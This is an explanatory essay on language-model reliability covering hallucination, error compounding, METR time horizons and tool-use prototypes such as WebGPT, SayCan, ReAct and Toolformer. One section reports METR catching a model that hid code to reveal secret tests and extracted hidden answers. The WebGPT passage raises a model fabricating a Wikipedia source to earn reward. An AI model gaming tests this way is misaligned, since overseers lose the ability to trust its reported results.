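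They also mostly use problems that have an answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds some that don't, on the grounds that a dependable model should detect and report when it can't solve a problem. Its 4,473 tests are built from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and get harder in steps, so that researchers can find the point where a model fails. The four models it examines, including o4-mini, were already old or small when it appeared in August 2026.

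## Reliability: false statements and errors that accumulate

The skeptics' most practical argument is that even if a system is usually right, nobody can leave it to work alone if they can't predict when it will be wrong. On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would often do what users wanted and sometimes not, and that it would "remain difficult to anticipate which in advance". In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), Marcus repeats the prediction and judges that every model since has had the same problem.

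A calculation with invented figures shows why predictability matters. A clerk needs 10 minutes to summarize a file and 8 minutes to check a summary against the file. A model writes 100 summaries and gets 95 right. The clerk doesn't know which five are wrong, so checking them all takes 800 minutes, and rewriting the bad ones takes 50. Working alone would have taken 1,000 minutes, so the model saves only 15 percent. If a second model is equally accurate but marks ten summaries as doubtful, including all five bad ones, the clerk needs only 130 minutes to check those ten and rewrite the five.

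The argument is weaker where answers are easy to check. Marcus accepts that unreliable suggestions are fine for programmers, who constantly test what they write. The argument is strongest where a mistake has serious consequences and looks just like a right answer.

### Falsehoods learned from people

The best-known measurement of the time suggested that larger models would make the problem worse. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They distinguished two kinds of false answer. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes. GPT-3 also said that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, which many people believe and write. Lin and colleagues call this second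 kind an imitative falsehood. The training text makes the false answer likely, so a better predictor should give it more often.

They graded each answer twice, for whether it avoided saying anything false and for whether it was informative.

| Who answered | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
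| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | | 87% |

The famous result in the first column looks less dramatic next to the last column. "No comment" counts as true, so a model can score well by saying little. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Small models were no better than large ones at supplying true information. The prompt that raised the largest model's score to 58 percent did so mostly by making its answers noncommittal.

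While writing the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues also dropped those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. But the decline in truthfulness doesn't come only from these choices. Truthfulness also fell in a family of models they had not used for filtering, from 43.6 percent of answers true at the smallest size to 26.8 percent at the largest. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests. The decline was therefore confined to questions where popular belief is wrong.

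Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning models on something other than imitation of web text would do more to make them truthful than scaling alone. Later results soon supported this. Models trained with human feedback or given a web browser did better on the test, and in several new families the largest versions improved with size again. But the improvement was slow. Extending a straight line through the InstructGPT results gave a multiple-choice score of only 48 percent for a model with $10^{20}$ parameters, although Lin and colleagues expected real progress to be faster.

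In November 2022 Meta put online a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works, and presented it as a tool for summarizing research and writing scientific articles. It gave users confident encyclopedia entries on nonsense, such as the history of bears in space, and references to papers that did not exist. Meta withdrew the demo after three days. About two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up, and kept it online. Nobody had measured how often Galactica was wrong, so its withdrawal is better evidence of what people would tolerate from a scientific tool than of how unreliable it was. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts that a group of lawyers had to pay $5,000 for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had invented and that they believed were real.

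### Why training on prediction produces false statements

The lawyers' cases were not on the web for a model to copy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a good text predictor will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

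Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next such statement would be about somebody new is roughly that same share, 20 percent. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text does, about one question in five will concern a birthday the model has never seen, and its guess will be right about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues conclude that after pretraining the model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

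A model that doesn't know someone's birthday could avoid a false answer by saying "I don't know", but pretraining discourages that. People who write about birthdays usually state them, so a model that kept predicting "I don't know" would predict their text badly and have a high loss.

The general proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Call the set of valid statements $V$ and the set of plausible errors $E$, and turn the model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half of it errors picked at random. If the judge rejects a share $m$ of the valid statements and accepts a share $f$ of the errors, its own error rate is $(m+f)/2$. Both kinds of mistake turn up again when the model writes:

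- Every error the judge accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, and there are $f|E|$ of them, so together they make up more than $f$ of what the model writes.
- A share $m$ of real text falls below the judge's threshold. If the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match real frequencies, about $m$ of its own writing falls below the threshold too. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, so the rest is errors.

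Adding the two gives the theorem, in which $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated:

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{error rate in judging}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

A birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is tiny. A calibrated model therefore writes falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is true. The proof doesn't assume that the model writes one token at a time, so generating text another way would not avoid the problem.

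Some false statements have a more ordinary cause and disappear when models improve. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

Marcus considers hallucination inherent to the technology. Kalai and colleagues accept this only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They give the example of a program that has a list of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is nearly useless, so the practical question is how much usefulness a developer must give up to eliminate false statements. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being fixable, but the example is enough to show that hallucination is not strictly inevitable.

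They blame the persistence of hallucination on exams. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 percent sure should then always guess, and developers who want high scores will train it to do so. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $p$ then expects to gain

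$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model that is 75 percent sure can expect to lose 1.5 by answering.

OpenAI illustrated the point in 2025 with two of its small models. They answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web search.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
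|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini does slightly better under the usual scoring, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers. Neither figure is a general hallucination rate. SimpleQA was built from questions that earlier models got wrong, and a model does far better when it can search or has the relevant document in its prompt. Newer models have also replaced both models. A claim that a model "hallucinates 5 percent of the time" means little unless it includes the kind of question, whether the model could look things up, and how often it declined to answer.

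The clerk in the earlier example needed a model that marks its doubtful answers, and pretraining provides good information for doing this. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, which helped make chatbots pleasant to use, the probabilities became a poorer guide to its accuracy.

### LeCun's formula

Work that takes hours needs a long series of steps to go right. LeCun argued that this rules out models that write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance of getting through one token safely is $1-e$, and if the errors are independent, the chances multiply:

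$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

for an answer of $n$ tokens. His slides, as the trade site PPC Land transcribed them, say of this decline, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

If each token independently has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance of a faultless answer halves every $\ln 2/(-\ln(1-e))$ tokens, or roughly every $0.69/e$. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles, approximately, the length of answer a model can produce with the same chance of being faultless. At an error rate of 1 percent, that chance halves about every 69 tokens, which is a short paragraph, and a 1,000-token answer is faultless about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.1 percent, it halves about every 693 tokens, and a 1,000-token answer is faultless 37 percent of the time.

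The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. The third assumption matters most. The table shows the chance of completing a task when each step has a 5 percent chance of going wrong.

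| | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 36% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| The agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

Repairing nine errors in ten is equivalent to making a tenth as many. It postpones the collapse without preventing it, since one error in ten still ruins everything. But Miranda also describes a process in which a system that has gone wrong can get back on track at any later step, with probability $r$ each time. The chance of being on track then settles where losses and recoveries balance, at

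$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 5 percent and $r$ at 45 percent, this is 90 percent however long the task lasts. Mistakes in programs and proofs can be corrected later, because the author can go back and fix line 10 after writing line 500, but sending money to the wrong account can't be corrected this way.

A LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, contains both the quickest reply to LeCun and a better version of his argument. The reply is that a model writing out its reasoning sometimes reaches a wrong answer and then corrects it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. The better version is that a model learns by imitating people, and its training data rarely includes mistakes like its own. If it writes in a chess analysis that the queen was captured when she wasn't, it continues from a position that doesn't exist, and chess books have no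 examples of how to recover from that. The participant who made this argument tested it on GPT-4, which played sensible chess for more than twenty moves before it lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

That participant thought the solution would be a collection of model mistakes with human-written corrections, but that it would have to be many times larger than the internet and so would probably never exist. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems later provided something similar without human corrections, because a model trained on its own attempts also gets practice at detecting its mistakes.

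Later evidence fits this account. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors raised the rate of later ones in models that answered without first reasoning, while the Chinese model Qwen3, in its reasoning mode, stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was therefore too optimistic for the first kind of model and too pessimistic for the second. Even a small model without much reasoning training may recover from an error. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a Llama 3 model the start of a sentence naming Mark Zuckerberg as the CEO of Apple, and the model continued, "Wait, no that's not true." In other attempts it went along with the mistake. Asking a model to reconsider does not reliably correct errors, because it may abandon a correct answer.

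### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has collected the most direct evidence on whether agents fail the way LeCun's formula predicts. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, reports agents' results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from seconds to many hours. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. They also calculated the horizon for 80 percent success.

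The 80 percent horizon was generally four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. Later that year GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The gap between the two horizons was not closing, but both had doubled about every seven months, so models were becoming more reliable on tasks of any given length.

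This resembles LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, which is the model Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work (a constant hazard rate), measured in the time a person would need. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one task has a 25 percent chance of completing a task twice as long. The model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, while in the data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter as long. Ord took the rough fit as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

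In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, $k$:

$$P(\text{success at length } t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

$T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon. When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's earlier model. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, and Ord took these to mean that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The two versions give similar results near the 50 percent mark but very different ones at the high success rates that dependable work requires. The table applies both to a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

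| Success required | Longest task, $k=1$ | Longest task, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

These figures depend heavily on the choice of curve, so they are not measurements of what the model can do. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times longer. These horizons are what many businesses would most like to know, but Ord called them "deeply uncertain".

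The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In January she had predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Equal growth in the horizon also does not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than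 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's human testers also failed about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a low success rate doesn't by itself make a system less dependable than an employee. But the testers' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. It was still above 20 percent at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would have given 6 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their own mistakes, or that the curve combines results from strong and weak testers.

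### Do agents fail at random?

Mixing tasks with different risks can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 50 percent risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10 percent risk. An agent would then complete 70 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of four-hour tasks. If every task instead carried a 30 percent risk per hour, the agent would still complete 70 percent of one-hour tasks but only 24 percent of four-hour tasks. The risk in the mixed set therefore seems to fall with time, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out this explanation, and that the same curve is even compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

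Zhao tested how errors build up within a single task by giving the open model Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. One version had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Over 800 attempts at each, the model got the first 24 steps right 87 percent of the time in the short version and 72 percent in the long one, so the same steps were harder when more steps followed them. A second model, from OpenAI, showed a larger effect at twice the length. LeCun's first assumption, that the error rate is constant, did not hold in these tests, but the error rate was higher in the longer task, which supports his conclusion.

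Most of the effect in the first model came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave that model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its errors fell back to the level of the short version. This suggests that cutting long work into pieces and checking each result before passing it on would help, provided a person or a program can do the checking. Both models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading agent writing software.

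Repeated attempts at the same task show how predictable failure is. If an agent failed at random, several runs of one task should often include both successes and failures. According to a count by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60 percent if each run were independent. Another analysis Zhao cites found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which it has an even chance of succeeding once. It would be four times shorter if the hazard rate were constant and the same for every task.

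Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends more on the task than on chance variation between attempts, so the skeptics' word "unpredictably" is too strong. A company that runs the same kinds of jobs every day can learn within a week which ones its agent handles. That experience helps less with a new job, and looking for disagreement between repeated runs won't expose a mistake that all the agents make. How far such benchmark results carry over to office work is a separate question. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

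### Mistakes and disobedience

A model may also be able to do a task but do something other than what the user asked. METR (2026) saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR meant to keep secret. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could not give a straightforward figure for the model's time horizon because the result depended heavily on how it counted such runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

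Better models make fewer errors of competence, but that is no reason to expect them to depart from instructions less often, since finding a way to cheat a test takes skill. Cheating also weakens the best reply to LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, which is that an agent can get through a thousand steps if tests catch its errors along the way. That reply assumes the agent responds to a failed test by fixing its work, but an agent can instead look up the expected answer and pass with the error still in place.

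## Working prototypes: from producing words to using tools

Unreliability was also Marcus's first answer when a student asked in November 2022 why Amazon had not used the new models to fix Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. GPT-3 could write essays, but Alexa still couldn't hold a conversation. Amazon was laying off thousands of people that month, and specialists in AI and language were especially hard hit. The Alexa business had reportedly lost $10 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *Why Alexa still can't carry on fluent dialogues despite significant AI progress*.

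Marcus, in *How come smart assistants have virtually no ability to converse*, doubted that ignorance, cost or a lack of computing power was the explanation. He published five other reasons on November 22, eight days before ChatGPT came out:

1. Language models make too many errors. Amazon would rather have people trust Alexa for a few things, like timers and music, than sell them a broader assistant that they stop using.
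2. Nobody knows how to stop the models entirely from insulting users, giving bad advice or making things up.
3. Any of these could damage Amazon's brand or lead to lawsuits.
4. If Alexa could talk freely, people would expect it to do things it can't, such as washing the dishes.
5. The models produce "words, not actions". Amazon would need another system to turn their sentences into commands for lights and blinds, and nobody knew how to build a reliable one.

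The fifth reason is the most fundamental, because it would apply even to a model whose sentences were always true and polite. Marcus concluded that a talking assistant reliable enough to control millions of homes was "still a long, long way away".

### Timers and music

Voice assistants had made little progress for years. Amazon had sold over 100 million Echo products by March 2019, but a follow-up question or a misplaced "umm" easily confused Alexa, as MIT Technology Review's *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today’s AI* reported. Even "What's the temperature?" was difficult, because the speaker might mean the weather, the thermostat or the oven. People mostly used Alexa to set timers, play music and check the weather or sports scores. Amazon's devices business was losing money because these uses earned little, according to Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you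 buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025).

Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, thought in 2019 that the only way to make an assistant really smart was to "give it eyes and let it explore the world". Boris Katz of MIT, whose early work on answering questions in ordinary language had helped make voice assistants possible, held a similar view. Interviewed for *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), he called the assistants "so incredibly stupid". He gave the example of a robot helping someone pack. When told that a book won't fit in the red box "because it is too small", the robot has to know that "it" means the box. GPT-2's writing impressed Katz, but he wasn't sure it taught researchers anything, and he compared the approach to raising a baby by leaving an encyclopedia in the crib.

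In December 2022, Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* called Marcus's explanation sensible and plausible. A reader objected that a language model must have some internal representation of what its sentence means, which software could pass on to a robot. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that it contained no explicit model of meaning, only patterns of which words occur together. Whoever was right, Google researchers had already been using a language model to direct a robot for eight months without needing to extract a representation of meaning from it.

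### A browser with ten commands

One way around the fifth reason is to train the model to write commands instead of prose. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did this at OpenAI almost a year before Marcus's post. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling, and quoting a passage. Answering a question works as follows:

1. The model receives the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of its progress so far.
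2. It writes one command. An ordinary program carries the command out and sends back an updated description.
3. This repeats until the model ends the search or reaches a limit, such as 100 actions. If it writes anything that isn't a valid command, the program ignores it but still counts it as an action.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages it quoted, and cites them.

GPT-3 could not do this without further training, because it had never seen the commands. Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser and fine-tuned the model on them. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train a reward model. Their best system writes 64 answers to each question and submits the one the reward model scores highest.

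Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred the system's answers 56 percent of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69 percent of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers. The first comparison is more informative, because both sides used the same browser and cited sources, while some Reddit answers were careless. But it still favored the model, which had 64 tries at each question, while each person wrote one answer.

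On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 54 percent of WebGPT's answers were both true and informative, up from GPT-3's best of 21 percent but far below the human score. WebGPT could still draw on unreliable sources. Asked whether a wish made in a dream comes true, it answered that the power of thought can make it happen. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make such answers more convincing, and that their training rewarded WebGPT for choosing references that raters would find persuasive over a fair selection of sources.

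The WebGPT paper also warned that giving models more commands could be dangerous. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create the source it needed, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for doing so. WebGPT could only search and follow links. In 2026, METR caught models with far more freedom extracting hidden answers, which makes the worry look reasonable.

### A robot's opinion of the plan

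A robot has a harder problem than a browser, because a sensible suggestion may be impossible in the room where it stands. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved this by not letting the model write freely. Their system, SayCan, has a list of skills that the robot has already learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model, Google's PaLM, estimates how likely each description is as the next step in carrying out the instruction. A second network, trained on the robot's earlier successes and failures, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill now. The system multiplies the two and picks the skill with the highest product:

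$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\text{success of } \pi \mid \text{scene})\times p(\text{description of } \pi \mid \text{instruction})$$

Suppose someone reports a spill and no sponge is in view. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
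| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The robot goes to find a sponge even though the language model gave a higher score to picking one up. The system then adds this step to the text and prompts the model for the next one, until the model's choice is "done". Every option is already something the robot can attempt, so the system doesn't need to translate a sentence into an action.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, such as bringing a drink and a snack to someone who had just exercised. In a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74 percent of the 101. In a real office kitchen, the planning rate fell only to 81 percent, but the execution rate fell to 60 percent.

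The researchers write in their introduction that adding the robot's estimates "nearly doubles" performance, but their results show a smaller gain. With the estimates, 84 percent of plans were correct, compared with 67 percent when the system simply took the skill the language model rated highest, and 74 percent when the model wrote its own steps and software matched each to the nearest skill. Removing the language model did much more damage. When the researchers gave the whole instruction directly to the robot's control network, it carried out none of the 101 instructions. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model lowered the success rate from 74 to 61 percent, which supports the component claim, because the same robot performed better with a better text predictor.

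The robot often could not carry out a correct plan. After SayCan learned to use drawers, it planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. The language model also made mistakes, such as stopping after one of two objects, or ignoring the "isn't" in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. And SayCan could not reliably detect a failed step. If the robot dropped the sponge, the system could go on as if the robot were still holding it.

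Marcus knew about SayCan when he wrote his post on Alexa, which mentions his earlier essay about it. In the post, he calls putting such technology in robots even riskier. He was therefore denying that anyone could connect words to actions reliably, not that anyone had done it at all. SayCan's 60 percent success rate in a kitchen with 15 kinds of object supports his view.

### Thinking between actions

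*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) dealt with the missing feedback by interleaving three kinds of text. In a thought, the model reasons in plain language about what to do. In an action, it writes a command. An observation is the text the environment sends back, which the model reads in full before its next thought. Thoughts change nothing outside the model, but they stay in its input and can guide later steps.

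In one household game, a model that produced actions without written thoughts missed the fact that the sink held no pepper shaker and kept issuing impossible commands. A model that also writes out its thoughts can note that the sink is empty and that pepper shakers are more often in cabinets. Yao and colleagues got PaLM to write such thoughts by putting one to six worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Thought and action | Action only | Another method |
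|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (text-based household games) | 71% | 45% | 37%, a system trained on 100,000 demonstrations per type of task |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a description) | 40% | 30% | 29%, trained on human purchases |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 61% | 59% | 56%, thought only |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two or more Wikipedia pages) | 27% | 26% | 29%, thought only |

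The ALFWorld scores for prompting come from the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57 percent across the six, and its worst prompt, at 48 percent, beat the best prompt without thoughts. The trained system was a fairly weak baseline, as other researchers had done much better with a fine-tuned GPT-2, which Yao and colleagues note. In WebShop, human experts succeeded 60 percent of the time.

In a sample of failures on the HotpotQA test, invented facts caused 56 percent when the model only reasoned and none when it could also search Wikipedia. But the share caused by reasoning errors rose from 16 to 47 percent, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same steps, and useless search results caused another 23 percent. The system scored highest, 35 percent, when it combined the two methods and could fall back from one to the other, for example by searching when its reasoning gave inconsistent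 answers. Systems trained specifically for the test scored about 68 percent.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It finds that performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depends mostly on how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and that replacing words with synonyms can disrupt it. This is a good reason not to take ReAct's scores as proof that PaLM could plan. The finding matters less for ReAct's design, because developers can train a model on the loop instead of relying on examples. Yao and colleagues had already fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 successful runs, and it beat every prompting method they tried on a 62-billion-parameter model. The loop was still in use in 2026, when *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* described the same sequence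 of thought, tool call and observation for a system that assists with 3D printing.

### Letting prediction choose the tools

These systems all needed people to show the model how to act. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to a handful of examples for each tool. The model then generated its own tool calls and was trained on the ones that helped it predict the text that followed. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and it had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering program.

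First, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. For example, it could add a call to the calculator just before the "29%" in a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants passing a test. The researchers ran all the calls and kept a call only if its result made the next few words easier to predict:

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

Here $L^+$ is the loss on the following words when the model has seen the call and its result. $L^-$ is the loss without them, or with the call but not the result, whichever is lower. Including the second case ensures that a call isn't kept just because its question contains a hint. The threshold $\tau$ is the minimum improvement required to keep a call. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the calls that passed this filter left in.

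Their published examples show how well the rule sorts useful calls from useless ones.

| Text | Tool call | $L^- - L^+$ | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the Nile | Asks for the length and gets 6,853 km | 2.08 | Yes |
| "Catch this fast train to success!" | Finds a Canadian pop single from 1971 | 0.92 | No |
| A Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey | Translates the heading | 0.70 | Yes |
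| "85 patients (23%)" | Divides 85 by 23 | −0.02 | No |

With a threshold of 1, the rule would discard the helpful translation along with the pop single. It also measures agreement with the text rather than truth. If a web page gets a sum wrong, the calculator's correct answer makes the page harder to predict, so the rule will tend to discard the call.

With a calculator, Toolformer did much better at arithmetic than GPT-3, which had about 25 times as many parameters. On three sets of word problems, Toolformer scored 40, 29 and 44 percent, compared with 14, 10 and 20 for GPT-3 and 8, 5 and 10 for plain GPT-J. Searching Wikipedia helped less, raising the score on TriviaQA from 44 to 49 percent, still well short of GPT-3's 66. The search engine often returned irrelevant pages, and Toolformer could not rephrase a query or look further down the results.

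Schick and colleagues present Toolformer as a model that decides for itself when to use a tool, but their test setup made tool calls much more likely. The software started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if another token was more likely. When the opening token had to be the most likely one, the model made a call on only 8.5 percent of the questions in one set and scored 19 percent, about the same as without tools. With the looser rule, it made a call on every question and scored 26 percent.

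The software also allowed only one call per question, so the model could not look up today's date and then use it in a search. Even so, Toolformer is the most direct reply to Marcus's fifth reason, and it came out less than three months after his post. A tool call is a string of words, so a model that predicts words can learn to write one. Model size mattered here too, as most of the tools made little difference in models with fewer than about 775 million parameters.

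### What four prototypes could prove

A single working system refutes the claim that something can't be done. These four systems showed that a language model could operate software and direct a robot through ordinary text, without a breakthrough in the theory of meaning. They could not show that people would be satisfied with such a system at home, because their builders chose the tasks, the tools and the rooms. The purchases in WebShop were also simulated, so mistakes didn't lose anyone money.

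SayCan's score fell 14 points when it moved from the mock kitchen to the real one, even though the two had the same layout, which gives some idea of how much a prototype's score depends on its surroundings. Large numbers of users create a further problem. If ten million households each give an assistant ten commands a day and 99.9 percent of the commands work, 100,000 fail every day.

But a prototype can also understate what an idea will achieve, because its builders have to use the models available at the time. SayCan improved as soon as its builders switched to a better language model. Its 60 percent success rate in 2022 reflected PaLM and the one robot arm as much as the approach.

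### One request, step by step

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, such as restaurant booking. In June it added function calling to its programming interface. A developer describes each available function to the model, including its name, its purpose and the information it needs. OpenAI had trained the models to recognize when a request calls for one of these functions and to reply with a command in a fixed format. Suppose somebody tells a home assistant to turn the bedroom down to 18 degrees at eleven tonight:

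1. Software converts the speech to text and sends it to the model, together with the list of functions. One of them is called `set_temperature` and needs a room, a temperature and a time.
2. The model writes a structured command: `{"function": "set_temperature", "room": "bedroom", "celsius": 18, "time": "23:00"}`.
3. An ordinary program checks the command, sends it to the thermostat and returns a short text such as `{"status": "scheduled"}`.
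4. The model reads this result and tells the user that the bedroom will go down to 18 degrees at eleven.

The model doesn't control the thermostat directly. The program in the third step is the "other system" that Marcus said Amazon would need, and it is simple because the model no longer writes free prose. Developers can prevent malformed commands by letting the model choose only tokens that keep the command valid, much as SayCan allowed only skills on its list, but other mistakes are harder to catch.

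| What goes wrong | Example | Does checking the format catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown function | A command for a heater the house does not have | Yes |
| Wrong value | "bathroom" instead of "bedroom" | No |
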